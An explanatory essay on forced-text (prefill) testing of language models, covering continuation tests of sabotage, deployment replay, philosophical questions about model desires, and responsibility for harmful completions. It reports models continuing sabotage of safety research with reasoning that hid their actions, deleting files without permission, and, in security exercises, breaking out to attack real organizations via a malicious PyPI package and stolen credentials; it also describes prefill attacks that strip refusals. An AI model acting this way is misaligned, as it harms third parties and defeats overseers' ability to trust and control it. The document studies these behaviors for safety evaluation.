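Outside testers ran both kinds of test on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a new model. In the unforced test, Mythos Preview never compromised safety research and almost never refused to help with it. In the continuation test, each model received a record of work in which the assistant had already taken small steps to undermine the research.

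Mythos Preview actively continued from the forced start in 12% of cases. When it did, its output often did not match its written reasoning, which suggests concealment. The last column below shows the continuation rate multiplied by the mismatch rate.

| Model | Carried on | Mismatch, among those cases | Carried on with a mismatch, among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% | 65% | 7.8% |
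| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% | 0.3% |

Mythos Preview continued from the forced start four times as often as Opus 4.6, but it continued with a mismatch about fifty times as often. The second ratio is rough because the older models' figures may rest on very few cases. The rate of continuing fell to 7% in a later version of Mythos Preview.

If two models never misbehave in an unforced test, the test can't distinguish them. The continuation test did find a difference between models, which is the best reason to run one. That difference doesn't show that Mythos Preview is four times as likely as Opus 4.6 to start sabotaging research. Anthropic says the test is not a direct proxy for behavior in deployment, because a model would first have to begin the sabotage itself. Anthropic also regards the weakness as fairly narrow.

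The weakness matters more where one model takes over another's work. When safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In one test of attacks on coding agents, Anthropic found that about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to the older model. The older model then has to continue from assistant turns it didn't write. If the first model had begun to undermine the work, the user would want the one taking over to report the problem and repair it.

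Later system cards give a score for "full-turn prefill susceptibility". In a large set of simulated conversations, an investigating model can write complete harmful turns in the tested model's voice, and a judging model then scores how concerning the tested model's behavior is. The scores go up to 10 and depend on which scenarios Anthropic includes, so they are useful for ranking models but don't measure how often models misbehave.

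On this score, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 and less so than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also showed more misaligned behavior in general than Opus 5 and less than the other two. But Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures of alignment and yet was slightly more susceptible to forced text. A developer therefore can't infer resistance to a forced start from good behavior elsewhere.

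### Starting from real sessions

A tester can use real misconduct instead of inventing it. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 whichever model the session came from, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model that was. Each model took a destructive action less than half the time, even though one of the two had originally done so at every one of these points.

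Choosing sessions because something went wrong in them creates a bias. Suppose models A and B each cause damage 30% of the time in 1% of situations and never in the rest, and their risky situations don't overlap. If a tester starts only from A's failures, A will cause damage in 30% of trials and B in none, although both have the same overall rate of 0.3%. Using sessions from both models, as Anthropic did, helps expose this bias.

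Random selection avoids the problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI replays ordinary ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Any earlier assistant turns stay in place, so this test also uses forced text, but that text comes from a closely related model in a real conversation.

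The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misconduct. They compared the replays with what the new models did after release:

- When the real rate of some misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble for earlier models, did so in 7.
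- For GPT-5.4, replay did little better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories.
- The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live product. To measure the effect of the conversations themselves, they used the same software to have GPT-5.4 continue two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's time in use and one from GPT-5.4's own. The two rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, and part of that may reflect changes in what people were asking. So assistant turns written by a similar model in reply to real requests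 make a forecast only somewhat less accurate. A forced opening can shift a rate far more, by a factor of 10,000 in the earlier invented example.

Replayed conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test suite. One of the main doubts about the sabotage study is that the model may have recognized the test. Replay removes that doubt for everyday misconduct, but not for sabotage.

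The main weakness of replay is that it can miss rare harms. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the measured rate for the oversampling. For example, suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives a model access to a live database, and the model damages the database in one in 1,000 of those. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 with a database and probably no damage. A sample of 50,000 database conversations would contain about 50 cases of damage, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate of one in a million.

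The same correction is harder to apply to forced openings. A developer can count how often people connect a database, but for most invented misconduct nobody knows how often the model would write the opening itself, and it may do so too rarely to estimate the rate from any practical sample.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because the files and services they used may have changed since. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the missing results for OpenAI's internal coding agent. At first, a model trying to pick the real session over the simulated one chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator got the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past results and read-only access to network services.

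Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI found them least reliable for technical and agentic misconduct, where use has changed most since the chats took place. Continuation tests are mostly about that kind of misconduct, so public replays are not yet a good substitute for those tests.

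### Errors in opposite directions

Readers will overestimate the risk if they treat the rate at which a model continues misconduct after a forced start as its rate of misconduct in ordinary use. Mythos Preview's 12% rate of continuing sabotage applies only after sabotage has begun, and the testers never saw it start sabotage on its own.

A forced start can also understate the risk. The model may detect that it did not write the misconduct and behave better than if it had started the misconduct itself. In preference experiments by Wang and colleagues, warning Claude Opus 4.5 about inserted text made it resist more often, so awareness of tampering can change a model's behavior.

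A simple calculation shows how large the understatement could be. If a model notices the insertion in a share d of trials and never carries on when it notices, then

rate of carrying on when it does not notice = observed rate / (1 − d)

The observed rate for the later version of Mythos Preview was 7%. If the model noticed half the time (d = 0.5), the hidden rate would be 14%. If it noticed 88% of the time, as often as Opus 4.5 disowned misconduct, the hidden rate would be 58%.

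The higher figure is an extreme case because it assumes that noticing always stops misconduct. Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between detecting forced text and resisting it. Opus 4.5 also gave its verdict only when asked. Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 2.2% of cases in the continuation test, compared with 12% in the unforced test. This is some evidence that the forced records did not make it more suspicious, although it was right 74% of the time when asked to tell such records from real sessions.

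Some of the understatement would remain even if the model didn't notice the forced start. A model that starts sabotage on its own normally has reasons for it in its context, and those reasons are still there at the next step. When the start is forced, the context may contain no such reasons, or ones that influence the model less. In the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, sentences that the model had written for that context changed its decisions much more than sentences from elsewhere.

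These two errors don't cancel, because the overstatement concerns whether a model would start misconduct and the understatement concerns whether it would continue. Correcting for noticing can't raise the rate of sustained misconduct in ordinary use above the rate at which the model starts. If unforced tests show that a model starts in fewer than 0.3% of tasks, and it continues 58% of the time, it would sustain misconduct in fewer than 0.2% of tasks. If it continues 7% of the time, the limit would be about 0.02%. More unforced trials would lower both limits, while another continuation test would only help choose between them.

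### Who can force the words

A forced start is a practical threat when an attacker can write in the model's turn. Anyone who has a model's weights can force any text at any point, so the 57.0% rate of harmful results that Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B-Chat after 40 forced tokens reflects a real risk. Forcing may not add much to the danger, however, because a person with the weights can also retrain the model, and a few small updates removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals.

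The provider of a hosted model decides whether to accept forced openings, and Anthropic no longer accepts them for its recent models. Before that, it did not allow them when a model's extended reasoning was switched on. Anthropic regards making a model complete an unfinished turn as a stronger form of forcing than giving it complete turns.

| Who | Opening of the current reply | Reasoning | Complete earlier turns |
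|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer using a recent Claude model | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's own testers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a recent Claude model produced harmful text 57% of the time after a forced opening, that rate would apply only to laboratory tests as long as Anthropic kept the weights secure and the restriction on forced openings in place. Anthropic could still conclude from it that the model's safety training was shallow, which other attacks might exploit.

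The restriction doesn't cover complete earlier turns, but Mythos 5.1's score for full-turn susceptibility may still overstate what a customer could make the model do. Some of the investigations behind the score also forced the model's reasoning, which customers can't do. Separate scores with and without forced reasoning would show the size of any overstatement.

Blocking forced openings also makes outside research harder. Without special access, independent testers can no longer check how a recent Claude model recovers from a bad opening, so they have to rely on invented earlier turns or the company's own results.

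### What to report with the rate

Readers need to know how the tester obtained the rate at which a model carries on before they can tell which claim that rate supports. The invented figures below describe a test of a coding agent, with 1,000 trials in each condition.

| What to state | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Length and place of the forced text | 400 tokens, in two complete earlier turns |
| Surprise in excess of entropy | 180 nats in total, 0.45 per token |
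| Misconduct with no forced text | 0% |
| Misconduct after forced misconduct | 7% |
| Misconduct after harmless forced text of the same length | 2% |
| Share of forced turns that the model disowned | 40% |
| Share of its own comparable turns that it disowned | 5% |
| Who could do this | Any developer who uses the public interface |

The model misbehaved 7% of the time after a forced start containing misconduct. In the harmless control, where it continued someone else's honest work, it still misbehaved 2% of the time, so the forced misconduct accounts for only about 5 percentage points. Without the control, a reader would attribute the whole 7% to the model's willingness to continue wrongdoing.

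With an excess of 180 nats, the model would practically never write these turns itself, so the 7% doesn't measure how often it would start. The model started in 0% of 1,000 trials, which puts that rate below about 0.3%. To test a forced start closer to the model's own conduct, a tester can replace the turns with text that has a smaller excess and see whether the 7% holds.

The disavowals help to check whether the test understates the rate of misconduct. If all 70 cases of misconduct came from the 600 trials in which the model accepted the forced turns as its own, the rate among those trials was 11.7%. If misconduct was equally common whether or not the model disowned the turns, noticing that they were forced probably made little difference. This comparison is flawed because the tester asks about authorship after the model has acted, and a model that continued the misconduct may be more inclined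 to accept the earlier turns as its own. The tester can avoid this problem by asking in a separate copy of the conversation before the model acts.

Outside testers who can't calculate how likely the tested model was to produce the forced text can still report which model wrote it. They can also repeat the test using honest work from the tested model's own sessions, with only the edits needed to introduce the misconduct.

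## When a forced statement supports the claim that a model wants something

People use forced text to ask about a model's motives as well as its conduct. Suppose that a user asks a chatbot to introduce itself, and a tester forces the start of the reply, shown in bold:

**What I want most is** to write a long poem about the sea.

In this invented example, the tester supplied the claim that the model wants something, and the model added only the poem and the sea. Nearly every grammatical ending to those five words names a desire, so a model with no desires would name one too. The sentence is therefore no evidence that the model wants anything. If the model does have desires, the sentence could still be evidence that one of them is to write about the sea, but judging that requires some idea of what wanting would be for a language model.

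### What a desire would have to be

For interpretivists, a desire is part of the best explanation of a whole pattern of behavior. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Beliefs and desires explain actions only together, so a single action fits many combinations. A model that mentions the sea might want to write about it, or it might believe the user likes the sea and want to please her. To tell which, a tester could have the user say that she hates the sea and see what the model writes next. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point about dispositionalists, who think that to have a desire is to be disposed to act in certain ways. They have to look at all of a system's dispositions, and one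 forced sentence shows very little of them.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the wider evidence about models is inconclusive. Coding agents break a large task into steps, test their work and revise their plans, and it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and each session starts without memories of the last. The most serious problem may be instability. If a slight change in a question produces very different behavior, it is hard to find one goal that all of the behavior promotes.

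Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each session might produce a separate agent, so an agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. The forced sentence about the sea might then help create the desire it seems to report, because the agent in that conversation may now steer toward the sea. The second is that every session might share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different words in different settings. The forced sentence would then reveal little about that goal. This second reply is hard to test, since a hidden wish to please could explain almost any output.

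In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers sets aside whether a model's desires are real and argues that the models people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behavior can be interpreted as showing that desire. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, cites his warning that quasi-desires are easy to have. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has a quasi-desire to cover the floor.

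Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. Different hardware may produce each reply, but each reply builds on the earlier ones. Forced text becomes part of that history, and the model produces later replies as if the quasi-agent had said it. If the model then keeps returning to the sea, it may have a quasi-desire to write about the sea, but only in that thread. Attributing the same quasi-desire to the model in other conversations would require separate evidence.

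The blog post objects that the concept of quasi-belief explains little, because a model told to play a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behavior is enough for interpretation, even if a model has no quasi-beliefs or quasi-desires in areas where it is inconsistent. The post also describes a thought experiment in which two models take turns writing the tokens of one reply, and predicts that the reply would still be coherent. A forced completion is a simpler case of shared writing, with a person in place of one of the models, so the coherence of the whole sentence doesn't show that a single quasi-agent produced it.

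### Whether the sentence means anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more basic objection. They imagine a woman named Sita who sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal and her intention determines what the word means.

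Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this point from ambiguous words to all words, since the same sounds or marks could belong to many possible languages. They also argue that language models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires, so their outputs have none, even though readers can learn true things from them. If they are right, the ending about the sea cannot report a desire. The tester may have meant something by the first five words, but that doesn't make the rest a statement by the model.

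This argument leaves open whether the model has desires that its words do not express. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a person who recites French sentences without knowing French. That person may mean nothing by the sentences but still has beliefs and desires. A model's choices could likewise be evidence of what it wants, even if its sentences meant nothing.

Other philosophers reject the premise that models have no intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that models can use new names to refer to things, and find this easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the models than by describing how they work inside. An interpretivist would count the fact that this explanation is easier as direct evidence that the models have such states.

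In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend the more modest position that the common habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots is a reasonable starting point that later evidence can overturn. They are more cautious about consciousness, which they think demands more of a system. Critics often argue that a model lacks some ability because its performance collapses when the task changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the failure may have another explanation. For example, models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters, so the mistake doesn't prove that they can't count.

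By the same standard, a model that stops mentioning the sea after a small change of wording might still want to write about it. But this charitable starting point gives little support to the forced sentence, because it depends on extended conversation with a partner who seems coherent and motivated. Here, the tester already knows why the sentence is about wanting.

### Four tests of a stated want

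On any account that allows models to have desires, a tester needs to see more behavior. If a desire explains a pattern, the pattern should persist when the tester changes the wording or forces text that pushes the other way. It should also appear when nobody forces any words, and the desire should affect choices in which the model has to give something up. The table below shows invented results from applying these tests to the opening case, with 100 trials in each row.

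| What the tester does | Trials in which the model names or chooses the sea |
|---|---|
| Forces "What I want most is" | 62 |
| Forces "If I could have one thing, it would be" | 55 |
| Forces "When I ask whether I want anything, I find" | 8 |
| Forces "The sea bores me. What I want most is" | 3 |
| Lets the model write about anything | 2 |
| Offers a poem about the sea or another of equal length | 54 |
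| Offers a poem about the sea or another half as long | 11 |

The model still names the sea after the first change of wording but not after the second, which lets it say that it wants nothing. A tester who tried only openings that presuppose a desire would have missed this. *Value Leakage* (2026) similarly varies the wording of direct questions, asking models to rate activities from 0 to 100 for enjoyment, for enthusiasm and as a way to spend a free day. Even a consistent answer is only modest evidence of a desire, because post-trained models tend to pick the same few subjects for many purposes.

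When the forced text argues against the sea, the number falls from 62 to 3, so the model mostly follows whatever the tester wrote. But Claude Opus 4.5, as described earlier, often returned to its usual preference after text that argued against it. As with other forced half-sentences, the tester should also score the sentences that follow.

When nothing is forced, the model writes about the sea only twice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues ran a real version of this test in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026). They told 20 models they had free time and could write anything they liked, and collected 20 essays from each. A grading model labeled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The models' choices differed more when they also had web search and a computer to use. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while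 GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A tester who offers free time in only one form may therefore get a misleading picture of what a model does when left alone.

The last two rows require the model to write the poem it chooses. When the poems are the same length, 54 choices out of 100 are what one would expect from a model with no preference. When the poem about the sea is twice as long as the alternative, the model usually avoids it. But writing a longer poem may not take a model more effort in any meaningful sense. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues measure effort in tokens but accept that a model's effort, if it has any, could consist of something else.

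A model that passed all four tests would have at least a quasi-desire, and many interpretivists would call it a desire. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that its sentences meant anything. A model told to play a poet obsessed with the sea might also pass every test in that conversation. Testers therefore need to repeat the tests without such instructions before attributing the desire to anything beyond the character.

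### Choosing between A and B

Many studies of what models want use a different kind of forcing. The model writes its own answer, but the question allows only two, usually labeled A and B. If software blocks every other answer, the reported preference for A is

P(A | A or B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a model would answer "neither" 96% of the time, A 3% and B 1%. In a survey that counted only A and B, it would be recorded as preferring A 75% of the time. Researchers more often restrict the answer through instructions, which the model may not follow, but the result can hide the same reluctance to choose.

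Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such instructions to ask 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 possible outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to offset any preference for a letter. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

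P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is one point higher than y's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means a single ranking can account for most of a model's choices.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings hold outside the A-or-B format, although the model still only had to name a painting.

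The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues changed the labels, rephrased the question, added typing errors to it, translated it into six other languages or placed it after long programming logs. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

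In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result depended on forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favored some countries over others. When they repeated the comparisons on a five-point scale that included a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries received the same score.

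The neutral answer doesn't settle what GPT-4o values, because it is a statement too. A person may sincerely say that all lives count equally and still give more to charities at home. Mazeika and colleagues expected the model to deny the bias if asked outright, and they argued that only a large set of choices would reveal it. Khan and colleagues reply that the choices result largely from how researchers ask for them. To decide between these views, researchers could give the model a realistic task, such as dividing an aid budget, and see whether it still favors the same countries when it can treat them equally.

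In other experiments, Khan and colleagues found that superficial changes had large effects. They gave five models 180 survey questions, reversed the order of the answers, and asked for either a number or the full text. The average shift in their answers was often larger than the typical difference between the populations of different countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking models to give reasons before rating cover letters significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

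These results conflict with the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. The correlation between two sets of utilities doesn't change if every utility in one set rises by the same amount, so it can miss a shift in the average answer. The two studies also used different questions. A model may rank outcomes in roughly the same order across formats while giving unstable answers to survey questions about culture.

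A choice that changes with the order of the options can still be informative. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always choosing A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. A survey that used only one order would have recorded a firm preference for $3,000 or for the car. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split instead, and it made the utilities fit the models' other choices much better.

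### Choices a model has to carry out

Answering a survey question requires no further work from a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made their 20 models begin the task they had chosen. In one experiment, the models could do either a certain number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same length of output, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, so a general wish to write less cannot explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

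The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. All else being equal, a model would choose such a question over one without that drawback only about 14% of the time. A model could show this preference without ever stating it, so a forced sentence about what it wants might not reveal it.

Another result connects free behavior with restricted choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues took texts that models wrote when they could write anything, and had a model devise 20 questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ones that people posted on Quora, a question-and-answer site. The preference passes two of the four tests because it appears without forcing and guides choices that models have to act on. Style could still explain part of it, since a model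 wrote the favored questions, people wrote the others, and the models liked well-written questions in general.

Even when models had to do the work, several strongly favored one of the two positions, whatever the task. Mazeika and colleagues would read this bias as indifference, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues count the preference cycles it produces as incoherence. When they excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the link between capability and coherence was no longer statistically significant for a set of occupational tasks. Some of the apparent growth in coherent preferences may therefore come from weaker position bias in more capable models.

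A model's choices in one setting may also lead us to overestimate how much a preference guides its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' one-off decisions, of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences, with their decisions in strategic games. In the one-off decisions, every model seemed to care a great deal about the environment. In the games, the models' choices implied much less concern for the environment, and they also gave less weight to their partner's payoff.

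A better test of a model's preference may be how long it keeps working toward an outcome. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* had models carry out a task that led to a donation, and how long they kept working depended on who would receive the money. For the opening case, a tester could give the model a tedious job that ends with a chance to write about the sea in some trials and about another subject in others. If the model works equally long in both, the forced sentence gives no reason to think it wants to write about the sea.

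## Who is responsible for a harmful forced completion

Suppose that a man with a grudge uses a writing app that lets people start the model's reply. He types the words in bold, and the model finishes the sentence:

**The owner of the bakery on Mill Street went to prison for** hiding three years of income from the tax office.

Suppose a man forces a model to complete a sentence with the false claim that a bakery's owner has been to prison. He posts the sentence online, and the bakery loses half its customers. Someone who asks who is responsible might want to know whose act the sentence is, whose character it reflects, or who should answer for the bakery's losses.

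The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability, in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to a person, in Watson's sense, if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes this as the difference between being responsible and holding someone responsible. Both kinds require an act. Some philosophers think a single concept underlies them, but with a language model, one party can be responsible in the first sense and another in the second.

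### Words the model did not contribute

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act compulsory when its cause lies outside the agent and the agent contributes nothing to it. His examples are a man carried somewhere by the wind and a man in the power of others. Forced words fit this description. The accusation that the baker went to prison would have appeared in the reply whatever the model's weights were, so it is entirely the act of the man who typed it.

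The model did contribute the tax fraud. Aristotle also discusses acts of this kind, which he calls mixed. For example, a crew throws its cargo overboard in a storm, or a man does something shameful because a tyrant holds his parents and children. Nobody would choose such an act for its own sake, but the agent moves his own limbs and the act is worth choosing at that moment. Aristotle therefore considers mixed acts closer to voluntary ones. People may still pardon the agent if the pressure was more than anyone could withstand.

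The model was under a kind of pressure when it finished the sentence about the baker, because the grammar required it to name a crime. It could have corrected the accusation in its next sentence, and if it had gone on to describe the trial instead, grammar would explain much less. Comparing models helps show whether any of them could have resisted the pressure. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples of recovery, and it usually resisted forced openings that the original did not, so the original's failures came largely from its training.

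Dependence on earlier text is too broad an excuse for a language model, because everything it writes depends on its context, so the excuse would cover every output. Aristotle rejects a similar excuse, that pleasant things compel us from outside. He replies that if they did, every act would be compulsory, since people do everything for the sake of such things.

### Where the comparison with coerced people fails

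A tyrant can coerce a man by threatening his family because the man cares about them and would lose them by refusing. A forced opening contains no threat, and no one has identified anything the model would lose by refusing in the next sentence. The model therefore lacks the excuse that makes us sympathize with the tyrant's victim.

A coerced person also knows that someone is coercing him. Aristotle lists facts a person may not know when he acts, such as what he is doing, whom he is doing it to and what instrument he is using. He says that nobody sane could be ignorant of who is acting, "for how could he not know himself?" A language model can be wrong about who is acting, because a forced opening falsely shows that it has already begun to comply.

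The continuation is therefore more like an act done in ignorance than one done under threat. But Aristotle counts an act done in ignorance as involuntary only if the agent is pained by it and repents. If the agent doesn't care, Aristotle calls the act "not voluntary". This test doesn't help much with models, because their apologies for forced words often reflect only the style or content of those words.

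### Models misled about where they were

How much ignorance excuses an agent depends partly on why it was ignorant and whether it could have found out the truth. Anthropic had to judge such a case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had attacked real organizations during security exercises in which they were supposed to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

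In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three such incidents. It considered them closer to operational failures at the time, because the models often described the internet as simulated. In September it reported a fourth and judged the conduct misaligned. It found that the models read evidence in ways that favored continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, they labeled 79% as likely to come from real systems.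 During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the evidence and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. With signs of a real system in the evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The signs made no clear difference to its actions, and it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

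Aristotle allows people to be punished for ignorance they are responsible for. His examples are people who commit offenses while drunk, whose penalties are doubled, and people who fail to learn something through carelessness. Mythos 5 resembles the careless people because it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was instead unaware that it lacked authorization to attack a real company. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had authorization 75% of the time. The company had nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and the model could reach it from the exercise network. In reruns, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the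 operator prohibited access. Opus 4.7 evidently responded to information about permission, but it almost never raised the question itself.

A model has less excuse when it is given a false context than when its words are forced, because it still chooses every word and action and can look for evidence, ask a question or stop. An investigator can ask whether the conduct would have been acceptable if the context had been true, and whether the model had good reason to keep believing the context. Mythos 5 has a partial defense on the first point, because breaking into a simulated machine harms nobody, but a poor one on the second. The same questions apply to what a model writes after a forced opening, since the opening is itself a false context, but not to the forced words, which the model did not write.

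An internal research model at Anthropic broke into another organization's systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point without a forced statement, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. With a statement forced into its reasoning that the situation was real, it backed off every time, and with one that the internet was simulated, it never did. The model deserves little credit or blame for what it concluded in the forced runs, because Anthropic wrote those conclusions. The 5.5% rate is better evidence of how the model would judge the situation on its own.

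A tester who writes a model's earlier turns supplies part of the misconduct, whereas turns the model produced itself are part of the conduct under judgment. This difference remains even if a model's own turns influence it much as forced turns would, as they may have in one Anthropic test. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task just before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step.

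Calling a model "misaligned" is a judgment of its character, in Watson's sense of what its conduct expresses. That judgment does not settle who should answer to the organizations the models attacked. Anthropic trained the models and ran the exercises, which an outside partner had built.

### Who could have foreseen and prevented the harm

Two considerations that matter in deciding who should answer are how easily each party could have foreseen the harm and how easily each could have prevented it. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand combined them in a formula for negligence. Someone is careless if they omit a precaution for which

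B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only some of the harm, the comparison should include only that part.

**The person who forced the text** has the weakest excuse in the bakery case. He chose a false accusation and published it, though he could have avoided the harm by doing neither. The model contributed so little that he could easily have written the whole sentence himself.

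The person who forces the text bears less of the responsibility when the model supplies something he could not have written. If he forces three bland words of agreement and the model adds accurate instructions for something dangerous, he should still answer for seeking the instructions and for whatever he does with them, but those who made them available to him share the responsibility. Forcing text is also not wrong in itself, since a tester who forces the same three words and keeps the result in a laboratory harms nobody.

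**The deployer**, in this case the company behind the writing app, knows exactly which words the user typed, information that neither the public nor the model has. It could mark those words whenever someone shares a reply, or it could stop accepting forced openings. Suppose that people force 2 million openings a year and one in 100,000 leads to a harmful post, with an average loss of $3,000. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. If marking the user's words costs $5,000 and prevents half the loss, the company is careless not to do it. If blocking forced openings would cost $100,000 in lost business, the company is not careless under the formula if it keeps accepting them, even though blocking would prevent the whole loss.

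In the company's defense, most forced openings are routine, and the company can't check every sentence for false claims about strangers. When someone runs a model with public weights at home, there is no separate deployer.

**The developer** produced the weights that generated the continuation and, at least on a hosted service, can change them for every user at once. Harm after a forced opening has been foreseeable at least since Qi and colleagues published their results in 2024. Their remedy needed little data, and a developer of a hosted model can also refuse forced openings. The developer is still responsible even if the harmful text is attributed to a character other than the Assistant.

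Aristotle holds people responsible for being unjust or self-indulgent because they became so through their own repeated acts. A model did not choose its training, so by the same reasoning, responsibility for its character falls on whoever chose that training.

Anthropic's decisions about Mythos 5 are an example. It trained one version of the model with early forms of some exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake it made with imperfect information. In a later comparison, the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while a version with more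 exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8.

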